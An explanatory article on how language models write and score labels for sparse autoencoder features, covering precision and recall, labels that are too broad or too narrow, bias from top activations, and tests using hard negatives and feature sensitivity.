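# Over-broad, over-narrow and unlabellable features in automated interpretation

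## What is a feature label, and when is it wrong?

Automated interpretation uses one language model to describe, in ordinary words, what the internal parts of another neural network respond to. Researchers turned to it because a single network can yield millions of these parts, far too many for people to inspect by hand. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that its software could describe a million of them for about 200 dollars. The descriptions are short labels, such as "plural nouns" or "text in Arabic script". Researchers rely on these labels when they trace how a model reaches an answer, try to steer its behaviour or audit it for problems. A label can fit its feature badly in several ways, and published work does not use consistent terms for them.

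### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer the model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In parts of the network each number belongs to one neuron. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things, so working out what each neuron responds to is a poor way to understand the model. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

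A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to undo this mixing. Its first half, the encoder, turns the activations at one token into a longer list of feature activations:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of the model's activations at one token. The number $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the activation of feature $i$ at that token, and the feature "fires" when this number is above zero. The equation subtracts a learned offset, $\mathbf{b}_d$, from $\mathbf{x}$, multiplies the result by $W_e$, a matrix of learned weights with one row for each feature, and adds a second learned offset, $\mathbf{b}_e$. ReLU then replaces every negative number with zero.

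The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the original activations from the features:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, a fixed pattern across the model's activations that the decoder adds in proportion to how strongly the feature fires. The sum includes every feature in the dictionary, but nearly all its terms are zero at any one token.

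To produce this sparsity, Bricken and colleagues trained their SAE to minimise the squared error of the rebuilt activations plus a penalty on the total size of the feature activations (an L1 penalty), which drives most of them to zero. Other designs keep the $K$ largest activations and discard the rest. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, used 2,048 features and kept 64 of them at a time. Dictionaries for language models are often much larger. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 features on a layer of only 512 neurons.

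An SAE is trained to rebuild activations accurately and to use only a few features at a time. Neither goal requires the features to match anything that people have a word for, so a label is a hypothesis about a feature and needs testing.

### How researchers produce and test a label

The method predates its use on SAEs. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) applied it to the neurons of GPT-2 XL, with the much larger GPT-4 as the labeller. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) summarises the procedure. The OpenAI team ran GPT-2 XL over 50,000 excerpts, gave GPT-4 the 20 on which a neuron was most active, and asked it for a short explanation. GPT-4 then acted as a simulator, using the explanation to predict the neuron's activation at every token of some test text without seeing the true activations. The score was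 the correlation between predicted and true activations, where 1 meant perfect agreement and 0 meant none.

The vast majority of the first labels scored badly. OpenAI's announcement of *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reported labels for all 307,200 neurons, of which just over 1,000 scored 0.8 or more. In their contributions list, Bills and colleagues credit their co-author Leo Gao with first noticing that the explanations were too broad.

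Bricken and colleagues carried the method over to SAE features, with Anthropic's model Claude as both labeller and simulator, and found that Claude could predict the activations of features much better than those of neurons. The procedure has kept the same outline since. In the version by Paulo and colleagues it runs as follows:

1. The researchers run the model and its SAE over a corpus, in this case 10 million tokens of general text, and record where each feature fires.
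2. For each feature they choose example excerpts. Paulo and colleagues used 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each. Whether these come from the strongest activations or from the whole range makes a considerable difference to the label.
3. They give the excerpts to the explainer, a language model (here Llama 3.1 70B), with markers around the tokens on which the feature fires and the strength of each activation listed below. The prompt asks for a short, concise description and forbids a list of possible interpretations.
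4. They give the finished label to a scorer, a language model that has to predict from the label where the feature fires in other excerpts.

The last step has changed the most since 2023. Simulating a value for every token takes a lot of compute, and researchers traditionally ran the simulation on excerpts where the feature was active, which reveals little about text where it is inactive. Paulo and colleagues instead treat the label as a classifier that should separate active from inactive text, and they describe several tests of this kind that need less compute.

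In *detection*, the scorer reads the label and a few whole excerpts, and judges whether each excerpt activates the feature. An earlier account of the same software, posted in July 2024 by its developer, the research organisation EleutherAI, describes one way to choose the excerpts, which is to take five from each tenth of the feature's activation range and twenty random ones that do not activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, each excerpt has some tokens marked, either those on which the feature fires or others picked at random, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. For the *embedding* score, a small model is used instead of the scorer. It converts the label and the excerpts into vectors and ranks the excerpts by their similarity to the label. The score is the probability that an activating excerpt ranks above a non-activating one.

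Guessing scores about 0.5 on each of these tests. When Paulo and colleagues assigned labels to features at random, the median score was 0.51 on each. For a dictionary of 131,000 features trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B, the real labels had median scores of 0.76 on fuzzing, 0.74 on detection and 0.68 on embedding. A typical label therefore scores about halfway between chance and a perfect score on fuzzing and detection.

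The tests can disagree sharply about one label. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that their explainer labelled, in effect, as linking verbs in formal or descriptive prose. The label scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. A scorer can easily match a marked "is" to this label, but so many sentences contain a linking verb that the label does little to help pick out those on which the feature fires. Human ratings of 81 labels correlated most strongly with fuzzing scores (rank correlation 0.69), less strongly with detection scores (0.59) and only weakly with embedding scores (0.32).

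### Precision and recall of a label

All of these scores compress two separate questions into one number. Let $A$ be the set of tokens in a corpus on which the feature fires, and $L$ the set of tokens that fit the label. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap L|}{|A|} \qquad\qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap L|}{|L|}$$

where the bars count the tokens in a set and $A \cap L$ contains the tokens that belong to both. Recall is the share of the feature's activations that the label covers. Precision is the share of the text matching the label on which the feature really fires. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, express the same quantities as probabilities: recall is the chance that the concept is present given that the unit is active, and precision is the chance that the unit is active given that the concept is present. A label with low recall is over-narrow,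 and a label with low precision is over-broad.

In an invented example, a feature fires on the word "far" whenever it completes the phrase "so far", and nowhere else. The corpus contains 1,000 occurrences of "far", 200 of them in "so far". The phrase means "until now" in 150 of these ("no injuries so far") and concerns distance or degree in the other 50 ("so far from home").

| Candidate label | Tokens covered | Tokens covered on which the feature fires | Recall | Precision | Result |
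|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "far" in the phrase "so far" | 200 | 200 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Right |
| The word "far" | 1,000 | 200 | 1.00 | 0.20 | Over-broad |
| "far" in "so far", meaning "until now" | 150 | 150 | 0.75 | 1.00 | Over-narrow |

A label can also be too narrow and too broad at once. "Expressions meaning 'until now'" would miss the 50 uses about distance or degree and wrongly include "to date" and "as yet", on which the feature does not activate.

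Recall alone does not distinguish the first label in the table from the second, and precision alone does not distinguish the first from the third. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary neuron that responds to pets, for which the label "animal" has perfect recall and "dog" has perfect precision. They also show that a very common check, in which people judge whether a label fits the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, measures only recall. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) adds that this check ignores the unit's weaker activations. Even labels that do well in testing can have low precision. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues audited the labels that GPT-4 had scored highest in the work of Bills and colleagues, the top 0.6% of neurons, and measured a precision of 0.64, which means that roughly one in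 three predictions that the neuron would fire was wrong.

Real features are also less tidy than the invented one. Bricken and colleagues examined a feature whose natural label is "text in Arabic script". Such text made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired, so the label's recall is 0.81. The share was 25% among tokens that barely activated the feature and 98% among those that activated it strongly, so recall depends heavily on whether weak activations count. The label's precision was also imperfect, because the feature did not fire on several instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where another feature fired instead.

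### The word "sensitivity"

The word "sensitivity" has two meanings in this literature. Paulo and colleagues use it for the share of activating text that a label identifies, which is recall. Bricken and colleagues use it for how reliably a feature activates when its supposed context is present, which is the label's precision as defined above.

The third use of "sensitivity" involves no label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 excerpts on which a feature fires, asked it for ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many activated the feature. The word is best kept for this use, which describes the feature itself. The measurement matters for labels because some features fail to fire on many texts similar to those that activate them, and rewording the label can't fix that. Among 1,347 features whose labels scored at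 least 0.9 on a standard automated test, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts. The new texts don't seem to be the problem, since people rated 79% of those that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of further real examples. The sample probably leans towards simple features, since Tian and colleagues had to exclude most of the 10,000 they drew because they fired too rarely or stopped firing when the excerpts were shortened.

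When a feature has such gaps, any careful reader would write a label that covers text on which the feature does not activate. That label counts as over-broad, even though the defect is in the feature.

### When is a feature unlabellable?

A feature is unlabellable if no description within a stated length reaches a stated precision and recall on a given body of evidence. The term means little unless the length, precision, recall and evidence are all specified.

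Length is the clearest case. On any finite corpus, a list of every place where a feature fires has perfect precision and recall, so with no limit on length every feature has a perfect description, even if a useless one. In practice, labels are short. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, analysed 722 features that researchers had labelled by hand and found that the average label was just under three words long. The researchers had given 101 features the same label, "plural nouns". They had added notes to 70 of the 722, and more than half of these notes contained a qualification such as "mostly" or "except". One "plural nouns" feature, according to its note, activates in algebra contexts. If the note is right, the label is over-broad and a slightly longer one would fit.

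Studies also use different thresholds. OpenAI counted a neuron as well explained at a correlation of 0.8, while Tian and colleagues used a threshold of 0.9 on a different test. If a precision of 0.2 were enough, "the word 'far'" would pass as a label for the invented feature.

The evidence is whatever the labeller had to work from. An explainer that receives 32 tokens at a time is unlikely to correctly label a feature that depends on something much earlier in the document, and Paulo and colleagues expected their software to do badly on such features. EleutherAI reported a feature that fired on assorted function words and punctuation. The explainer found no pattern at first, but found one in the same feature after it also received a list of the tokens that the feature makes more likely, including "she" and "her".

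The definition is also hard to apply because it covers every possible label within the limit, while an automated procedure usually tries only one. A low score may mean that no good short label exists, or that the explainer failed to find it. OpenAI raised the first possibility for its neurons, suggesting that some might represent many concepts at once, or a single concept for which people have no word. Bricken and colleagues recalled features that made no sense to them at first but that they understood on closer inspection. If the test is strict, the share of features left without a good label is therefore likely to overstate how many are unlabellable. A lenient test lowers that share, because it passes labels that do not fit.

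## Why do labels fit the strongest activations and miss the rest?

An explainer can only describe the examples it receives, and researchers have usually chosen those on which a feature or neuron fires most strongly. The pattern tends to be clearest in these examples, but they are a tiny fraction of the feature's activations. Suppose a feature fires on 0.1% of tokens, which is more than most features do, according to Paulo and colleagues. In a corpus of 10 million tokens it fires 10,000 times, and the 40 strongest examples make up 0.4% of that total. If the other 99.6% look different, the label will be over-narrow because the explainer received none of them.

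### The "interpretability illusion" in BERT

Researchers ran into this problem with neurons before SAEs were widely used. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They took 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions posted on Quora, two sets of text from Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels. BERT's final layer represents each sentence as a list of 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each position in the list as a neuron. They picked neurons at random and, for each one, read the ten sentences in a collection that activated it most.

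The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 had a different theme in each of three datasets. Among the Quora questions, they were about the meaning of particular songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they began with a date and reported a historical event. In the novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Each dataset on its own suggests a clear label for the neuron, but that label is wrong for the other two.

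To find out how common this was, the researchers had pairs of annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained top sentences or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of neurons' top sentences, but in only 14% of the random sets. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Other sets contained the top sentences for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of all the neurons. Both annotators found a pattern in 82% of those. There is no reason to expect an arbitrary mixture to stand for a concept, so a clear pattern among the top examples is weak evidence that a unit stands for one.

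Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. First, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to resemble one another. Second, each collection occupies its own region of BERT's space, so the sentences at the far end differ from one collection to the next. Third, people are quick to see patterns. One annotator recorded 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6.

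Differences in activation strength probably contributed as well. A neuron's top ten sentences from two collections had overlapping activation ranges only 38% of the time. In the other cases, every top sentence from one collection activated the neuron more strongly than any from the other, so the second collection's "top" examples showed weaker activation. The neurons did have some stable meaning. For 1.9% of the neuron-word pairs that the researchers checked, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose, and this held in all four collections. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of pairs showed such a pattern, so most of these patterns did not carry over to other text.

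SAE features are less prone to this problem than neurons, but they still have it. Bricken and colleagues knew that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning when one reads only the top examples, so they divided each unit's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals. One author, who did not know which units were features and which were neurons, rated each interval separately against a single overall explanation. The median rating for neurons was 0, which meant that he could not form a hypothesis. The median for features was 12, on a scale where the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, but the explanations still fitted the features' stronger intervals better than their weaker ones.

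### How a test on top examples hides the gap

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how large the gap can be. A feature fires 10,000 times in a corpus. The explainer sees only examples from the strongest 1% and finds a pattern that covers all of them. The same pattern covers 30% of the other 9,900 activations. The recall of the label is then

$$0.01 \times 1.00 + 0.99 \times 0.30 = 0.307$$

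or about 31%. If the researchers test the label on further examples from the strongest 1%, they will measure a recall of 100%.

Adding random text to the test helps little. Bills and colleagues scored their labels on a mixture of the strongest examples and random excerpts. Bricken and colleagues point out that a sparse feature is inactive on most random text, so for such a feature this mixture mainly tests whether the label distinguishes large activations from zero. In the invented example, the 9,900 weaker activations would rarely appear in the test, so the label would pass.

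### Choosing examples from the whole range

The obvious remedy is to show the explainer weaker examples too. Paulo and colleagues tested this on more than 500 features from their Gemma 2 dictionary. Their explainer wrote labels for these features from three different selections of examples:

- the excerpts with the strongest activations;
- excerpts drawn at random from all those on which the feature fires;
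- a fixed number of excerpts from each part of the activation range.

They scored every label on 100 excerpts that activate the feature and 100 that do not. For the activating excerpts, they sorted the feature's activations by strength, split them into ten equal-sized groups (deciles) and took ten excerpts from each. Weak activations therefore made up the same share of these excerpts as of all the feature's activations. Bricken and colleagues instead divided the range of activation strengths into equal intervals, which gives strong activations more weight because they are far rarer.

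| Examples shown to the explainer | Median fuzzing score | Median detection score | Median embedding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest activations | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random activations | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Fixed number from each part of the range | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Labels written from examples across the whole activation range scored slightly higher on fuzzing and detection, while labels written from the strongest examples scored higher on embedding. These differences are small compared with the variation between features. For labels written from the strongest examples, the middle half of the fuzzing scores ran from 0.64 to 0.83.

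However, the two kinds of label make different mistakes, which the overall scores mostly hide. Labels from the strongest examples were better at rejecting text that doesn't activate the feature but worse at recognising text that does, especially when the activation was weak. Labels from the whole range also lost accuracy in the lowest deciles, but not as much. Since half of the test excerpts are inactive, a label can miss many of the activating ones and still score fairly well. The invented label above would recognise about 31 of the 100 activating excerpts. If it also rejected all 100 inactive ones, which is not hard when they are random text, it would score about 0.65.

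Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that fires most strongly on the word "buffer". When the explainer saw only the strongest examples, it produced a label about buffers as things that separate or protect, whether in chemistry, computing or physical barriers. When it saw examples from the full range of activation strengths, its label also included zones and cushions, as well as "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The narrow label scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while the wider one scored 0.95 and 0.93. "Buffy" has nothing to do with protection, so at weaker levels the feature seems to respond partly to spelling, which the strongest examples don't show.

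With the second feature, the wider selection made the label much worse. The strongest examples led to a label about food, leftovers and eating, which scored 0.89 on both tests. Examples from the whole range led to a vague label about tokens that come before or after prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. That label scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, both close to chance.

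The food label's high score is informative because the test also covered weak activations. If the test used the standard 100 activating and 100 inactive excerpts, a score of 0.89 means 178 correct answers out of 200. At most 100 of these were for inactive excerpts, so the scorer must have correctly identified at least 78 of the 100 activating ones. The food pattern therefore held over most of the feature's range, and the explainer missed it when the examples were more mixed. In this case the over-broad label was the explainer's mistake, because the feature has a good short description.

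Neither selection is best for every feature. Weaker examples help when they show part of the pattern that the strongest ones lack, as with "buffer", but they hurt when they make an existing pattern harder to spot.

### When the meaning changes with strength

Sometimes the weaker activations differ systematically from the strongest ones. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example from DINOv3, an image model. They trained a transcoder, a variant of the SAE, on one of its layers. To see what a feature responds to, they steered an image generator towards pictures that activate the feature to different degrees.

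For one feature, pictures with low activation showed green surfaces and line markings, as on a tennis court, but often no clear ball. At higher activations, a tennis ball appeared and then dominated the picture, while the surroundings varied more. Someone who saw only the strongest examples would label the feature "tennis ball", which would miss the pictures where it responds to the court, while the label "tennis" might cover both.

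This is a single feature that Zhou and colleagues chose as an illustration. The pictures are artificial, so confirming that the feature behaves this way on real input would require ordinary photographs. The method also depends on the generator. When Zhou and colleagues replaced it with one trained only on faces, the pictures were noticeably worse.

Lowering the cut-off for "strong" activations to include more examples would not fully solve the problem either. Zhou and colleagues argue that when strong activations are rare, most images above any cut-off lie only just above it. A small change in the cut-off can then replace many of the examples and make the feature appear to mean something else.

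Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found a sharper change in a neuron of ResNet-50, an image classifier. Its strongest activations came from snow and skiing, and its weaker ones from dog-like animals. They propose describing such a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, so that the description predicts how strongly the neuron will fire as well as whether it will fire. In the tennis example, a slightly more general label can cover both the court and the ball because they belong to one subject. But any short label that covered both skiing and dogs would also cover a great deal else.

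### Are weak activations noise or part of the meaning?

Researchers disagree about whether a label should cover weak activations. A label that leaves them out is over-narrow if they are part of what the feature represents. If they are noise, the label is good, and its recall is low only because the test included activations that don't matter.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied SAEs with up to 34 million features, trained on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. For four features with simple interpretations, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, they had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the feature's description matched the text on which it fired, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). They found that the match became looser as the activations weakened. They list several possible reasons: the strength of an activation may reflect the model's confidence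 that a concept is present, the feature may fire weakly on related concepts, other features may interfere with it, or the description may be slightly wrong. They do not expect the very weakest activations to mean much.

An Arabic-script feature studied by Bricken and colleagues gives some support to the view that weak activations are noise. The feature's weakest activations are mostly on other text. The researchers trained a second copy of their language model from a different random starting point, then trained an SAE on that copy. This SAE contained a very similar feature, with activations that had a 0.91 correlation with the first feature's, but its weakest activations were more specific to Arabic script. If firing weakly on other text were an essential part of how such models represent Arabic script, we would expect both features to do it to the same degree.

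Bricken and colleagues also suggest that weak activations could be misleading without being random, because the SAE may have learned a direction at a slight angle to the one that best represents the concept. Suppose, as a simplification, that a feature's activation is the length of the input along the feature's direction, and that this direction is off by 10 degrees. Text containing the right concept at a strength of 10 then produces an activation of $10\cos 10^\circ \approx 9.8$. Text containing an unrelated concept at the same strength, in the direction the feature leans towards, produces $10\sin 10^\circ \approx 1.7$. The strong activations would all come from the right concept, but many of the weak ones would come from the unrelated one. A label that covered both concepts would be accurate, but it would partly describe an error in the SAE.

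For another feature in the same study, by contrast, most of the weaker activations that looked like noise did so only because the test was too narrow. The feature fires on DNA sequences, and the researchers checked it with an automatic test that recognised only unbroken strings of the letters A, T, C and G. Many of its weaker activations failed this test, but when the researchers read a sample of the disagreements, the feature was right in all but two cases. It had fired, for example, on DNA written with spaces between groups of letters. It had also fired on the characters that conventionally come just before a sequence. These are not DNA, but when the researchers switched the feature off, the model became worse at predicting the DNA that followed.

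A more direct approach is to measure whether weak activations affect the model's output. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues used, a feature's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation, so each weak activation matters less than each strong one. But weak activations are much more numerous, and their effects can add up. For the Arabic feature, activations on text unrelated to Arabic did not add up to much. When the researchers weighted each activation by its strength, most of the total came from Arabic text.

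Oikarinen and Weng measured the combined effect in ResNet-50. They set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded how much the network's accuracy and error changed on each image in a standard test set. They then ranked the images by how strongly each one activated the neuron and added up the changes.

| Images, ranked by activation | Average share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Strongest 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% |
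| Strongest 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% |
| Strongest 2% | 10% |
| Strongest 10% | 31% |
| Strongest 50% | 77% |

The 15 images that activate the neuron most strongly have eight or nine times the effect of an average set of 15, but they account for almost none of the neuron's total effect. More than two thirds of the effect comes from images outside the top 10%. Basing an explanation on the top 15, as one earlier labelling method did, therefore leaves nearly all of the neuron's effect unexamined.

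These figures do not settle whether weak activations matter for SAE features. A ResNet-50 neuron responds at least weakly to a large share of images, whereas an SAE feature is at zero on nearly all text, so there is much less weak activity to add up. The measure also counts every change in the output, whether it makes the network's answer better or worse. Interference from unrelated concepts would change the output too, so a large combined effect shows that weak activations affect the output but does not show that they carry meaning.

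The evidence so far suggests the answer differs between features. The DNA feature's weak activations mostly fit its meaning, while many of the Arabic feature's weak activations probably do not. How much this matters also depends on the purpose of the label. Someone who uses the Arabic feature to detect Arabic text can ignore every activation below 5, where the label fits less well, but someone who wants to account for everything the feature contributes to the model's output has to include them. A label is therefore more useful if it comes with the range of activations for which it holds.

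## How does a label that is too broad pass the tests?

An over-broad label covers text on which the feature does not fire. The usual tests contain very little of that text, so they often miss the fault. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature that fires at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label covering every "stop" still gets a high score under the method of Bills and colleagues. Gao and colleagues argue that this score depends disproportionately on recall, and that the problem gets worse in larger dictionaries, where features are sparser and more specific.

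### Why random text rarely exposes the fault

Suppose the feature fires on 100 tokens per million, and "stop" occurs 2,000 times per million, including all 100 of those tokens. The label "the word 'stop'" then has a recall of 100% and a precision of 100/2,000, or 5%.

The label now goes through a detection test with 50 activating excerpts and 50 random inactive ones, each 32 tokens long. A scorer that applies the label correctly accepts every excerpt containing "stop", so it gets all 50 activating excerpts right. It goes wrong only on inactive excerpts that happen to contain the word. The chance of this for one excerpt is about

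$$1-(1-0.0019)^{32} \approx 0.059$$

because 1,900 tokens per million are a "stop" that leaves the feature inactive. That makes about 3 of the 50 random excerpts. The scorer answers about 97 of the 100 questions correctly, with a label that is wrong 95% of the time it applies.

More generally, let $R$ be the label's recall, $q$ the share of inactive excerpts that match the label, and $p$ the share of all excerpts in the corpus that activate the feature. With equal numbers of active and inactive excerpts in the test,

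$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{R + (1-q)}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{precision} = \frac{pR}{pR+(1-p)\,q}$$

The problem is worse for sparser features because a feature's rarity, $p$, affects the label's precision but not its accuracy on the test. If this feature fired on only 10 tokens per million, the precision of the "stop" label would fall to 0.5%, while its accuracy would stay at about 97%.

Random excerpts reveal that a label is too broad if it describes something common, like the linking-verb label that scored poorly on detection. But a label can be far too broad and still pass if what it describes is rare in ordinary text. Fuzzing has the same weakness in this example, because randomly marked tokens will seldom include a "stop" on which the feature doesn't activate.

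### Looking for counterexamples

The remedy is to include hard negatives, which are excerpts that resemble the activating text but do not activate the feature. For the "stop" feature, these might contain "bus stop" or "stop the car". The table compares three labels on the invented test, first with 50 random inactive excerpts and then with 50 hard negatives that all contain "stop". In this invented test, half of the feature's activations are in "don't stop" and half are in "can't stop".

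| Label | Recall | Precision | Accuracy, random negatives | Accuracy, hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "can't" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The word "stop" | 100% | 5% | 97% | 50% |
| "stop" after "don't" | 50% | 100% | 75% | 75% |

With random negatives, the over-broad label scores much higher than the label that misses half of the activations, even though the over-broad label is nearly always wrong when it applies. With hard negatives, it scores lower than the other label and does no better than guessing.

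A score on hard negatives does not estimate precision. In the test, half of the excerpts that the "stop" label accepts activate the feature, compared with 5% in the corpus. To measure precision, one has to collect text that matches the label, in the proportions in which it occurs in the corpus, and count how often the feature fires. This is easy for a single word, but for a label such as "polite refusals", a language model has to read the corpus to find the matches. If 2,000 tokens per million match, the model must read about 50,000 tokens to find 100 matches, and it must repeat the search for each label. Gao and colleagues call precision extremely expensive to evaluate when GPT-4 simulates the activations.

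They used a substitute that needs less compute, an improved version of an earlier method called Neuron to Graph, which describes a feature by patterns of tokens instead of an English sentence. It starts from up to 16 random excerpts on which the feature fires. For each one, it finds the shortest run of tokens, ending where the excerpt ends, that still activates the feature at no less than half its original strength. It then replaces individual tokens with padding to see which matter, and turns the others into wildcards. Searching text for the resulting patterns takes little compute, so it becomes practical to estimate both precision and recall.

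The results can differ widely between features. For one feature that Gao and colleagues show, the patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. For another, the figures were 0.06 and 0.05. Token patterns can express only very simple rules, so the second feature may still have a good English label. In SAEs that keep only the $K$ largest activations, the patterns had over 1.5 times the recall they had in standard ReLU SAEs, at slightly lower precision. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that the first type has fewer spurious activations. Some of what looks like an error in a label may therefore come from the SAE.

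#### An early audit of neuron labels

Researchers can test a label without searching a corpus by writing text that fits it. Huang and colleagues did this for neurons in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, the 2023 audit that found a precision of 0.64 among GPT-4's highest-scoring labels. They sampled 300 neurons of GPT-2 XL whose labels had scored at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each in a sentence. The researchers then checked whether the neuron fired. To measure recall, they collected tokens on which the neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether these fitted the label.

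Recall was only 0.50, so the labels were often too narrow as well as too broad. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. A neuron labelled as responding to reflexive pronouns fired on "themselves" but not on "herself".

Huang and colleagues also compared the original scores with F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high. The correlation was −0.1, so among these labels a higher score did not indicate a more accurate label. But all 300 labels had scored at least 0.8, and such a narrow range of scores tends to weaken correlations.

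They attribute this to the same base-rate problem, since random excerpts rarely contain the text that the label wrongly includes. The original test used ten excerpts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label is "year 2000 and 2001". If 0.1% of excerpts contain "2001", the chance that any of the five random ones does is about 0.5%. The other 99.5% of tests would not reveal that half of the label is wrong.

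The measured precision of 0.64 depends on how GPT-3.5 chose its examples, and it weights each listed word or phrase equally, although some appear far more often than others in a corpus. The study also examined neurons, which are more often polysemantic than SAE features, and used labels that GPT-4 wrote in 2023. It is better evidence of a flaw in the scoring method than of how accurate labels are now.

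#### Counterexamples for SAE features

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, applied the idea of close counterexamples to SAEs. They looked for sentences that resemble a feature's activating sentences but do not activate it, and used them to try to falsify the label. They report that existing explanations tend to be too broad, and that the new test exposes biases in existing methods. They also replaced free-text labels with structured descriptions made up of components, which a tree-based procedure refines over several rounds. They report that both changes improved the explanations.

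Hard negatives can also come from the dictionary itself. For each feature, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 50 random excerpts on which the feature is inactive in one test. In a harder test, it uses up to 50 inactive excerpts on which a different feature with a similar decoder direction fires. These excerpts are a convenient source of near misses because features with similar directions often respond to related text. One language model writes the descriptions and another tests them, and the two then swap roles.

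A language model can also write new text to test a label. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined a feature of the model Qwen3-4B whose existing label was "English negative contractions using 'n't'". Test sentences with "won't" and "don't" did not activate the feature, but "can't" did. Another feature, from the model GPT-OSS-20B, had an existing label about land-based habitats, ecosystems and animals, but it responds to the word "terrestrial" and to pieces of that word.

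*SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a similar case. Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their labels, described a feature as responding to web development instructions. Text written to fit that description did not activate the feature, which is specific to the programming language Dart. Another feature had the label "third-person singular verbs" but fired on the word "Hates" in film titles.

In most of these cases, the explainer saw a narrow set of examples and described a wider category that includes them. The researchers chose the cases to show where their own methods did better, so the cases can't be used to estimate how common the mistake is. They do show that labels in public use can fail completely on text that fits them.

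### Features that skip similar text

A counterexample can arise even when the explainer has made no mistake, because a feature sometimes fails to fire on text that by any ordinary standard belongs with its activating examples. Tian and colleagues measure this problem with feature sensitivity, the share of newly written similar texts that activate a feature.

Ten of the 15 example excerpts for each feature had the strongest activations, and five came from a random sample weighted towards stronger ones. The prompt deliberately left out the label. In early trials, adding an automatic label made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues attributed this to labels that were sometimes too general. This is a small piece of independent evidence that over-broad labels cause problems in practice.

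The main analysis used a dictionary of one million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. Most of the 2,061 features that remained after filtering had high sensitivity, but the correlation between sensitivity and the automatic label score was only 0.24. There were 82 features that had high-scoring labels but fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of these fired on a fifth or fewer. The human ratings of the new texts look trustworthy, since the raters judged all 16 texts written for some other feature to be unrelated or only weakly related to the examples shown.

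A feature's natural label is too broad when the feature fires on only some of the texts that fit the label. If it fires on only a fifth of them, the label's precision on such texts is at most about 20%. The label can still score above 0.9, because random negatives rarely include texts that fit it. A more careful explainer would not help unless the texts on which the feature fails to fire followed a pattern that the explainer could describe.

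Tian and colleagues give the example of a feature for harmful requests. If it fires on all harmful requests, researchers can study it to learn how the model handles them in general. If it fires on only some, the findings apply to that subset, even though the label is the same.

Sensitivity is lower in larger dictionaries. It averaged between 0.92 and 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in dictionaries of one million. The decline remained after Tian and colleagues controlled for how often the features fire, and smaller dictionaries of seven different designs showed the same trend. The comparison is weakened by the filter, which removed 51% of the features in the 65,000-feature dictionaries and 79% in the million-feature ones. The averages for the largest dictionaries therefore describe a minority of their features.

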